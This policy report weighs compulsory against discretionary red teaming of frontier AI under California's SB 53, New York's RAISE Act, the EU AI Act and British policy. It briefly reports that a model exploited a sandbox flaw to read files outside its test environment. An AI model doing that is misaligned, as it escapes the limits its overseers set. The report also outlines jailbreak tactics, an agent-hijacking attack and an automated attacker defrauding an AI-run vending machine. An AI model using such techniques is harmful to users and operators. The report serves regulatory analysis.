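# When adversarial testing of AI should be compulsory and when it should be left to developers' own risk assessment

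## What adversarial testing is and which decisions a law can take over

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means trying to make an AI system fail, cause harm or reveal a dangerous capability, to find its weaknesses before someone malicious does. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, already test their models this way and often invite outsiders to do so too. Governments have not settled how much of this testing the law should require. They could leave it to each company's own risk assessment, require testing but let the company choose the method, or specify the tests and keep a model off the market until it passes them.

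The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, broadly defines the practice as a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with the developer. The name comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop game with blue pieces for its own side and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems.

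AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" from computer security and narrowed its meaning. A security red team may break into a building or trick an employee into giving up a password. With language models, the term came to mean mostly typing prompts, which CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, likens to stress-testing software. Majumdar and colleagues regret the change. They want the team to include policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the field where the system will be used, as well as engineers, and to start before anything is built by asking whether the problem needs AI at all.

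### How a campaign runs

The testers may be the developer's own staff, specialists it hires, a government institute, members of the public or another AI model. A human tester typically starts with a request the model should refuse and looks for a way round the refusal. Common tactics include overwhelming the model with complicated material, pretending to have a harmless reason for asking and slipping in malicious code, according to Andrew Eichen's 2024 overview for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If one attempt fails, the tester changes something and tries again. An attempt that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak.

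OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two government testing campaigns. In one, which began in May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Its testers wanted a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on almost any forbidden request. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two sides met about once a week, and OpenAI patched weaknesses as the institute kept testing, through the release of two products that summer. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led to engineering fixes, some to changes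 in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to retraining of the classifiers that screen content. The access helped testers find weaknesses faster, but an ordinary attacker would have had none of it and would not necessarily find the same ones.

The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Its team found two security holes and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. In certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day.

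Testers have to look for harmful actions, such as taking over a computer, differently from how they look for harmful text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the two: an agent can answer politely while it leaks data through one of its tools, and a tester who reads only the answer will miss the leak.

Much of the searching no longer needs a person. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) presents a model the company trained to attack other models. Much like a human tester, the model sends a prompt, observes the response and adjusts. In one trial, OpenAI had it attack a vending machine run by an AI agent in the company's office. GPT‑Red practised on a simulated copy, then attacked the live machine and reached all three of its goals: it got an expensive item marked down to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancelled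 another customer's order.

These campaigns can be very large. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip (about eighty years on a single chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models, in addition to work by human experts and external testers. Anthropic put its Fable model through a public bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding vulnerabilities. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreaks, but did find two jailbreaks that worked only on a specific task.

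Adversarial testing mainly produces a list of specific flaws, with enough detail for the developer to reproduce each one. Testers also report how the model itself behaves. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner had seen its Mythos 5.1 model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off test environment, to read files outside it. Testers often report an attack success rate too, which is the share of attempts that draw a forbidden response. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes this as the standard measure. In Anthropic's automated attacks, the rate was 5.4% for Fable and 56.6% for its Claude Opus 4.8, on tasks the company called mostly simple. The rate depends on which attacks the testers chose. If they find no flaws, the system may be sound, or the testers may not have been skilled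 enough to find its flaws.

### Benchmarks, capability evaluations, safeguard tests and audits

Laws and company reports use several related terms loosely, but a duty to carry out one of the activities they name does not require the others.

A fixed benchmark gives every model the same questions and scores the answers, usually by machine. It is good for comparing models and describing typical performance. In red teaming, testers look for the worst case and change their approach as they go. The glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the two as complementary, not interchangeable. Once testers have found an attack, the developer can turn it into a fixed test by storing it and running it again on the next model. OpenAI ran stored attacks on GPT-6 Astra before using its newest automated attackers to look for new ones.

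A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for example in hacking or biology, whether or not its safeguards would stop it. A safeguard test checks whether the protections around the model hold against a determined user. The UK institute ran both on GPT-5.5, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the results separately. In the capability evaluation, the institute had the model attack simulated computer networks, and the model failed to complete one that imitated the control system of an industrial cooling tower. In the safeguard test, experts found a universal jailbreak that drew out prohibited content on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied. Neither result implies the other. A model with weak safeguards may also be bad at hacking, in which case breaking them matters little, and a very capable model may be tolerable to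 release only because its safeguards hold. Safeguard tests are adversarial almost by definition, while capability evaluations are adversarial when the testers work hard to draw the ability out and otherwise may be little more than benchmarks.

An audit is an outside check on whether a developer does what the law, or its own published safety framework, commits it to do. The auditor may read records and interview staff without testing the model, so a company can pass an audit with a poor test if that is the test it promised. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction between testing and auditing in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, using "evaluation" for measuring what a model does and "verification" for checking whether claims about it are true.

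### Two meanings of "risk-based"

People on opposite sides of this dispute can all call their approach risk-based, because the phrase has two meanings. It can mean that the lawmaker or regulator sorts organisations or systems by risk and puts heavier duties on the riskier ones, or that each organisation assesses its own risk and chooses its controls to match. De Gregorio and Dunn (2022), in *The European risk-based approaches*, find both in European law. The General Data Protection Regulation takes what they call a bottom-up approach, leaving a company that handles personal data to evaluate the risk and pick the safeguards, whereas the AI Act (still a proposal when they wrote) fixes the categories of risk from the top down. The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, combines the two. It sorts providers into four tiers, and the very large platforms in the top tier then assess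 the risks of their own services and choose how to address them.

The dispute over compulsory testing is about whether developers may choose their tests based on their own assessment of risk. Every position in it is compatible with sorting developers by risk. For example, a law could make testing compulsory for frontier developers but not for the maker of a spam filter, and still let the frontier developers choose their own tests. This report calls that freedom to choose "risk-based discretion". Under the opposite arrangement, a fixed requirement, the law names a test that the developer must carry out whatever it thinks of its own risk.

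### The four decisions

Between full discretion and a fully fixed requirement there is a lot of room, because testing involves four separate decisions:

1. Whether to test at all.
2. What to test and how: which harms, which version of the model, by what methods and for how long.
3. Who does the testing: the developer's staff, a firm that the developer hires, or an external evaluator that someone else appoints.
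4. What follows from the result: nothing, a published summary, a report to a regulator, a compulsory repair, or a bar on release.

A law can take over one of these decisions and leave the rest alone. The EU AI Act, for instance, takes over the first for the riskiest general-purpose models and leaves much of the second open. Eichen describes a different split, in which a government decides who tests and part of what they test by giving independent testers a list of the outcomes it fears most, but sets no numerical standard. A law can also take over the first decision only partly. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, made adversarial testing one way for a company to show compliance but did not require it.

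Governments often settle the third decision without settling the fourth. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that governments there had given almost none of their testing bodies any power to act on their findings.

How detailed a rule is and how strongly it binds are also separate matters. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades policies' treatment of red teaming on a five-step scale, from no mention, through encouragement without a definition, to requirements that name particular methods and scenarios. A voluntary code can score fairly high on such a scale without binding anyone. The British government's code of practice, for example, suggests red teaming and states a preference for independent external testers, but a company may ignore it. A statute that requires everyone to "test adequately"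 is binding but settles very little about how they must test.

### One developer under three regimes

Suppose a company called Aldermoor has trained a new general-purpose model and wants to release it in six weeks. The model writes good code and can answer many questions about biology. Aldermoor employs five people who can attack the model. They worry less about biology than about hacking, because the company removed the most dangerous biology papers from the training data.

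Under risk-based discretion, Aldermoor makes all four decisions itself. It puts its five testers on hacking, runs a standard benchmark for biology, and brings in an outside firm for a few days because a large customer would like it to. In the fifth week, the team finds a universal jailbreak for hacking requests. Aldermoor patches what it can, judges the remaining risk acceptable and releases the model on the planned day. It may publish an account of this or keep it private. Relying on a benchmark for biology saves some weeks of work that may be unnecessary, but if that choice is wrong, nobody outside the company is in a position to notice before release.

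Now suppose that the law requires Aldermoor to do adversarial testing for serious harms, including those involving biology and hacking, and to keep a record, but leaves the method to the company. Aldermoor can no longer skip biology, but it can still give the job to the same five people, let them design the attacks, and allow them a week. The bigger change is probably the record, because Aldermoor must now write down what it tried and why it stopped, and a regulator who reads it may think a week was too short. When the jailbreak turns up in the fifth week, the company is in much the same position as before. Aldermoor decides whether its patch is good enough, unless the law also specifies what must follow a bad result.

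In the third regime the law names the tests, outsiders run them and the model has to pass. An approved evaluator sends its own biologists and security experts. The rules might give them 300 hours with the model, part of that time with the safeguards off, and require that they find no universal jailbreak. Aldermoor has to give them access to the version of its model that it guards most closely. Its release date depends on when the evaluator has a team free and on what that team finds. The jailbreak that Aldermoor handled under discretion with a patch and its own judgment now stops the release until the company has fixed the fault and the evaluator has tested again. Aldermoor's own testers can still look into anything else that concerns them, such as a stranger hijacking the model while it works as an agent, but the release no longer depends on their opinion of the model.

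Real laws may mix these. A legislature could specify the tests and let Aldermoor run them itself, or it could require outside testers without setting a pass mark. Either could fairly be called "compulsory testing".

Defenders of discretion say that a developer knows its own model and users best, and that a statutory list of tests would divert its effort from the most important risks. Others support a legal duty to test that leaves the method open. They believe every frontier developer should have to search for serious harms, but that testing methods change too fast for a legislature to specify. Advocates of prescribed tests argue that the possible harms are too large to let a company assess its own model. They would bar a model's release until independent testers have run named tests on it and an authority has accepted the results.

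## The case for letting developers choose their own tests

Defenders of risk-based discretion, who rarely claim that frontier models are harmless, argue mainly that the people who built a model are best placed to decide how to test it. A developer has the training records, the discarded early versions and the logs of how customers use the product, and it often notices a new ability well before outsiders do.

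Events in the spring of 2026 helped this argument. The White House was not ready for Anthropic's new model, Mythos, which could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Within 48 hours officials suggested vetting frontier models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) vets medicines, and then backed away from the idea. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, concluded in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready* (2026) that the government "has no reliable way to understand frontier capabilities as they emerge". Officials could hardly have written a test beforehand for an ability they learned about from its developer.

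A company that knows its model well may still not search hard for its faults, and outsiders with good access do find things that insiders miss. American government testers found the two security holes in ChatGPT Agent because they looked for them. Bailey accepts much of this. He opposes drug-style approval, but he wants the government's testing centre, CAISI, to have the staff and authority to work as a real evaluation partner, and developers to give officials an early, partly classified view of their results.

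### Different models and changing methods

A model that tutors schoolchildren and one that runs commands on a company's servers have few failures in common, so a statutory list of tests long enough for both would waste time on each. Even for a single model, much of the danger depends on who uses it and for what. Howell argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026) that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, and that developers cannot manage all the risk themselves. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin of the Hoover Institution considers regulation of AI's domestic uses broadly feasible and already under way. He is much less hopeful about regulating development at the global frontier, because he thinks structural constraints weaken the usual regulatory tools there.

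Britain follows this approach and leaves AI mostly to the regulators of each sector. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that this works well for some problems but is already under strain, and he calls for mandatory testing of the underlying models before deployment. He complains that Britain has "stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI models". He has a point about harms that belong to no sector. Someone who asks a general chatbot for help with a pathogen is not dealing with a bank or a hospital, so no sector regulator oversees the exchange. The variety of models is a good reason not to impose one long list of tests on all of them, but it is a weaker argument against requiring every frontier developer to test for a few very large harms.

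Rules that prescribe testing methods can also go out of date. Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that the drafters of the EU AI Act repeatedly wrote rules for the technology of the day, which then changed. Leicht makes the same criticism of SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill whose computing-power thresholds would not have reliably classified frontier models a year later. Testing has changed at least as fast. A law that set out good practice in 2023 would probably have described people typing prompts into a chatbot, and left out agents and automated attackers such as GPT‑Red.

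This is a strong objection to writing a test into a statute. It is weaker against a law that requires testing and lets an agency revise the methods, although agencies can also be slow to keep up.

Developers also tend to aim for the tests that the law names. Suppose the law had given Aldermoor, the imaginary developer with five testers, a fixed list of biology and hacking tests to run for itself. Its testers might have spent all six weeks on the list and had no time to check whether a stranger could hijack the model while it worked as an agent. A developer can also train a model to do well on a test it expects, which improves the model's score more than its safety. Supporters of fixed tests can answer that developers may do more than the minimum, and that a company that stops at the minimum would probably do even less without one. A regulator can also keep some tests secret or change them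 from one model to the next. But a small team like Aldermoor's would still have less time to look for other risks.

### Delay and cost

Compulsory testing can delay useful products, including ones that improve security. Bailey, citing the browser's maker, Mozilla, reports that the Firefox team used Mythos to fix more security bugs in April 2026 than in the previous 15 months combined, while the model was available only to selected organisations. If the model had been waiting for a licence, those bugs would have gone unfixed for longer.

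However, a law that required testing before general release, but exempted limited sharing, would have kept the benefit in this example. Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public. It was sharing the model with a small set of technology, finance and security organisations so that they could patch their systems first.

Bailey also objects to the comparison with medicines because the FDA deals with stable, well-understood products, whereas an AI system's behaviour shifts between testing and deployment. That is true, but it weakens a developer's own pre-release tests as much as an official's. If anything, it is a reason to keep testing after release.

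Cost also affects competition. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The high price of regulating AI* warns that broadly written state laws discourage benign tools, such as those that screen people or point them to help in a crisis, and protect established firms from newcomers. This is a fair concern about broad laws, but it applies much less to a duty that starts at several hundred million dollars of revenue, the threshold for most requirements in both leading American state laws.

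### What California and New York require

California adopted its present law after rejecting a stricter bill. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to carry out safety tests, undergo annual outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, and a year later the legislature passed SB 53 to carry out their recommendations. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature described the new bill as "very light-touch".

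The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. It must describe, among other things, how they define the level of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how they check models against that level, what protections they then apply and how they use outside assessors. They must also publish, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments, the results and how much outsiders took part.

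SB 53 describes the harms fairly exactly but does not name any test for them. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, through a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

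The law partly settles whether developers must test, because it requires them to summarise their assessments and they can't do that without making any. It leaves the method and the choice of tester to the developer. Its rule on bad results is unusual. The developer writes down how it will respond, and the state can seek a penalty if it does something else.

The amended version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is nearly a copy, differing mainly in its deadlines and in setting up an office to receive the reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

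| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| What a large developer must publish | A safety framework, reviewed every year; with each new model, a summary of risk assessments, results and outside involvement | The same documents, with the framework set out "in detail" |
| What the developer decides | Capability thresholds, tests, testers, safeguards and whether to release | The same |
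| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Who enforces | The Attorney General | The Attorney General; a new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting rules and fine companies that fail to register |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
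| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

These penalties are small. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover, and a negligible share for the largest. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to bring them closer to California's. Bad publicity may well worry a developer more than the fine does.

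Another weakness in the incentives is that a company takes on more legal risk by promising demanding tests than by promising vague ones, because the state penalises it for breaking its own framework. A company may also weaken its promises later, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers can therefore do the minimum under a discretionary system too, and they set that minimum themselves.

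The most direct criticism of SB 53 comes from ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), which argues that the law holds companies to their commitments but has no systematic way to verify that they keep them, so enforcement must rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text supports this criticism. Although it protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, it gives no agency the power to inspect a model or order a test.

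### Self-assessment at NIST and in the EU

The US has had a purely voluntary version since January 2023, when NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation first assigns responsibility for risk and works out where and how it will use a system. It then measures the risks it has found and decides which to treat, and in what order. The framework does not set an acceptable level of risk, and its suggested actions are not a checklist. A company could follow it conscientiously and do no adversarial testing if it judged the risk to be low.

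NIST also houses CAISI, which has voluntary agreements with most frontier developers to test their models before launch. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner cites these agreements as proof that government can work with the industry without confronting it. In June 2026 an executive order added what *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) calls the first federal review framework for frontier models.

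The EU AI Act allows a different kind of self-assessment. It lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and normally treats a system built for one of them as high-risk, which brings duties that include risk management and testing. Under Article 6(3), as the EU adopted it in 2024, the provider may conclude that its own listed system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must fit one of four descriptions:

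- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing human judgment or influencing it unless a person properly reviews the result;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The 2024 text also requires the provider to write down its reasoning before selling the system, register the system, and show the reasoning to the authorities if they ask.

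This sensibly exempts a program that sorts job applications by date from duties meant for one that ranks the applicants. But it gives providers more discretion than SB 53 does. A Californian developer chooses how to assess a danger named in the law, while a European provider can decide that the duties do not apply to its system at all. The obvious objection is that a company saves money by deciding it is exempt, and the written record deters a dishonest decision only if an authority asks to see it.

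### Disclosure as evidence for later rules

The most developed case for laws like SB 53 treats them as a way to learn what to regulate. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and twelve co-authors make this case in *Trust but Verify* (November 2026). They start from what they call an evidence dilemma. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, but one that waits may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by trusting companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules later. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the experts Newsom convened after his veto.

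Bailey, who is more sceptical of regulation, reaches a similar conclusion in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois (which also requires an outside audit). He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Most large developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, but the law made it possible to penalise them for ignoring their own frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such frameworks, with further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

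This argument is persuasive against people who want no law at all, but it has two gaps as an answer to people who want compulsory tests. The disclosures contain evidence only about the dangers a developer chose to examine, and each developer chooses how to measure them. If one company tests for help with biological weapons by benchmark and another by giving experts 300 hours with the model, a legislator cannot compare the results. The California Legislature recognised part of this problem. It found that developers' reports were not consistent enough and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but its law standardises the headings of the report and leaves the choice of tests to developers. A legislator who mainly wanted good evidence might well start by requiring a few common tests.

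The other difficulty is that a developer may publish its report on the day it releases the model, when an official who finds the testing inadequate can no longer prevent the release. Learning from disclosure works if the early harms are small enough to learn from. People who fear that the first serious failure could be a catastrophe have no reason to assume the early harms will be small, and this probably explains much of their disagreement with Bailey.

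Singer and colleagues say that California should go beyond SB 53 and needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models. Governor Newsom seems to agree. On 18 November 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, he proposed baseline safety standards and mandatory third-party oversight (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). The proposal fits the plan of disclosing first and regulating later, but it also means that the best-known example of the disclosure approach may not remain one for long.

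### Britain and access to foreign models

The British government opposes compulsory tests largely because Britain could lose access to foreign models, rather than because of the tests' quality. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain should not legislate alone, and he rejected mandatory outside testing before release (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). The most advanced models come from the United States and, after a delay, from China. If a British law led their developers to withhold them, he said, "that would be counterproductive" (Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026). He added that this was "not something any one country could pass a law for".

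The worry has a precedent. In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply. The EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, called this blackmail. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* describes the exchange and notes that Google was then offering its Bard chatbot in 180 countries but not in the EU or Canada, reportedly because of their privacy rules. But Altman said within days that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and Bard reached the EU that July, after a delay of some months. Britain is a smaller market, so a developer would give up less by skipping it, and Reynolds's fear has some basis.

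However, developers already let the UK AI Security Institute attack their models voluntarily. A law requiring the same tests would do Britain little harm if developers would accept it. If they would leave instead, the voluntary arrangement is less reliable than it seems. The argument also applies only to a country that acts alone and builds few frontier models, so it gives the United States no reason to avoid requiring tests. It would be much weaker if several large markets adopted the same tests together.

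British politicians are divided. In November MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), whose list of gaps in British law includes statutory powers for model access, independent verification of safety claims, and safety evidence before release. The MPs answer the economic argument by saying that Britain will benefit from AI only if people and firms adopt it, which they will not do unless they trust it. The government's own conduct is also mixed. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Letting ministers test models when they see a need is very different from requiring tests of every model, but foreign developers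 might dislike either policy.

### Honest assessment and an attentive reader

Letting developers choose their own tests works only if they judge their own risks fairly accurately. SB 53 deals with lying better than with honest mistakes. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that sincerely underrates a danger, runs a weak test and reports the result accurately has probably broken no rule. Aldermoor may have done this with its biology benchmark. Moses alleges that developers' internal risk reports consistently underestimate threats. If that is true, the case for letting developers choose is seriously weakened, because every other part of it relies on those reports.

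This approach also needs somebody to read the disclosures, understand them and act on them. Customers and journalists can do some of this, but companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review reports of critical incidents. It must also collect summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models and keep them confidential, but the law does not require it to act on them. New York's office will have one advantage, because the large developers must pay its running costs. It can demand further reports, but the statute gives it no power to test a model.

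## The case for a legal duty to test with the method left open

Supporters of a legal duty to test accept that developers know their own models best and that legislatures cannot keep up with testing methods. But they argue that a developer will tend to test too little if nobody checks, because it bears all the losses from a delayed release and only part of the losses from a disaster. They would therefore let the developer choose the method but allow a regulator to review the testing and reject it.

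*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of writing a requirement. A principle might require frontier systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to evaluate them for dangerous capabilities by following a named protocol. Rules give companies more certainty than principles and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit cases where the regulator does not know exactly what conduct would serve its purpose.

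Most laws fall somewhere between rules and principles. For each requirement, Schuett and colleagues would ask how specific it should get and who should specify it. They apply these questions to nine safety practices, one of which is model evaluation and red teaming. They generally recommend mandating principles first, although a few requirements could be rules from the start. Regulators and third parties should closely monitor how developers comply, and governments should urgently build up their own expertise. The law should then probably become more rule-based over time.

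Schuett and colleagues base this advice on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are immature, and that regulators have limited expertise and information. They think developers are best placed to improve the practices but have incentives that diverge from the public interest. They also assume that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They concede that anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules.

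Part of this argument has weakened since 2024 because testing has matured somewhat. A lawmaker could probably now require automated searches for jailbreaks and reruns of stored attacks by name without holding back better methods. The most important assumption is about regulators' judgment. An official who could not design a biology test can probably see that a short multiple-choice benchmark is too little for a model that knows a lot of biology. It is much harder to judge whether 300 hours of attacks by experts was enough, and an official who can do that is close to being able to write the rule.

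### Why regulate the planning

A theory from outside AI helps explain when an open method makes sense. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguish three points at which a government can step in. It can prescribe a food factory's equipment or procedures, limit contamination in the finished food, or require the factory to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow it. They call the last option management-based regulation.

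They argue that the choice depends on two conditions. If firms are similar, the government can prescribe the same action for all of them. If it can measure the result it wants, it can set a target and let each firm find the cheapest way to meet it. Requiring a planning process is most useful when firms differ and the result is hard to measure.

Frontier developers clearly meet the condition about measurement. The result that matters is the absence of a rare catastrophe, which nobody can measure in time, and substitutes such as the attack success rate are poor. It is less obvious that the firms differ much, since there are few of them and they train broadly similar models by broadly similar methods. One set of tests might suit them all. There is still reason to leave the method open, because the technology changes so fast that a test that suits every developer this year might suit none of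 them in two years.

Coglianese and Lazer describe planning duties as demanding for governments. What counts as good management is often unclear, and officials have to involve themselves at several stages of a firm's work instead of inspecting a machine or a finished product. A regulator therefore has to do more than collect the plans.

### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

The main working example is Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025. It covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on the model. The law presumes that a model trained with more than a certain amount of computation belongs to this group. The European Commission can also add a model, for example after an alert from the Act's panel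 of independent scientists, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives these providers four duties: to evaluate their models, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to keep the model and its hardware secure. The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

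On adversarial testing, the article gives only a purpose, a standard of quality and a duty to keep a record. It sets no minimum number of hours, required attacks or pass mark. A developer that did no adversarial testing would plainly break the law. Testing badly would also break it, but to prove that, someone would have to establish what the state of the art was.

The law gives providers three ways to show that they comply. They can follow an approved code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the Commission has requested from a European standards body. A company that meets the standard is then legally presumed to comply, as far as the standard covers the duty. A company that uses neither must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance". The code is voluntary only in that a company can choose another way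 to show compliance. Meta, for example, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, but it was still bound by Article 55 and had to make its own case.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The code's Safety and Security chapter expands the one clause on testing into a procedure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs the code first writes a safety framework stating when it will run lighter evaluations during development and how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must settle the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

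The developer then identifies the risks to test for. It can add to the list, but it must include four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

A signatory has much more freedom in choosing the tests. The chapter lists adversarial testing as one suitable method among several, along with benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do a task. A signatory cannot drop adversarial testing altogether, because Article 55 requires it, but it could test heavily this way for hacking and rely mainly on other methods for manipulation. Whichever methods it picks, the testers must try to draw out the model's full capabilities and leave room for open-ended exploration. The safeguards must also withstand adversarial attack.

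The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) limits the use of simple tests. Signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This exception makes sense for a weak model, since a simple benchmark may show that it has almost no knowledge of pathogens. It should rarely apply to a strong model, because a worrying benchmark score cannot rule out the risk.

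After testing, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case the testers failed to bring out some ability or attackers get around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead until it has dealt with the problem.

The documentation is the most demanding part. By the time a model is released, its developer must give the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, a report describing the tests, the scoring, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities and the testers' resources. For each relevant evaluation, the report must include five randomly selected samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the office can ask for more. An official can then see whether the testers in a "biology evaluation" seriously tried to get help with a weapon or asked textbook questions. California's SB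 53 requires only a summary.

Under the code, the imaginary developer Aldermoor could rely on its standard biology benchmark only if the benchmark conclusively ruled out the risk. That is unlikely for a model that can already answer many biology questions, so Aldermoor would probably have to find biologists to attack the model. But it would still judge its own patch for the hacking jailbreak, and it could release the model without waiting for an official's approval.

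### When an outsider must test

The Commission treats the involvement of outside testers as part of Article 55's duty to assess and mitigate risk, though the article does not mention them. Under the code, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess the model for systemic risk and must give them adequate access, according to a summary of the relevant appendices by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. That access can include the model's written reasoning, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards.

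A company need not use an outside evaluator if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already proved acceptable, or if it made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed. It must justify a decision not to use one in the report to the AI Office.

The exception for similar models is fairly narrow. The new model must score no higher than the older one on all the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the company must have no other reason to think it more dangerous. The older model must either predate the code or have gone through the full assessment itself. A developer therefore cannot reach a far more capable model that nobody outside has tested by releasing a series of slightly stronger ones, each exempted by comparison with the last.

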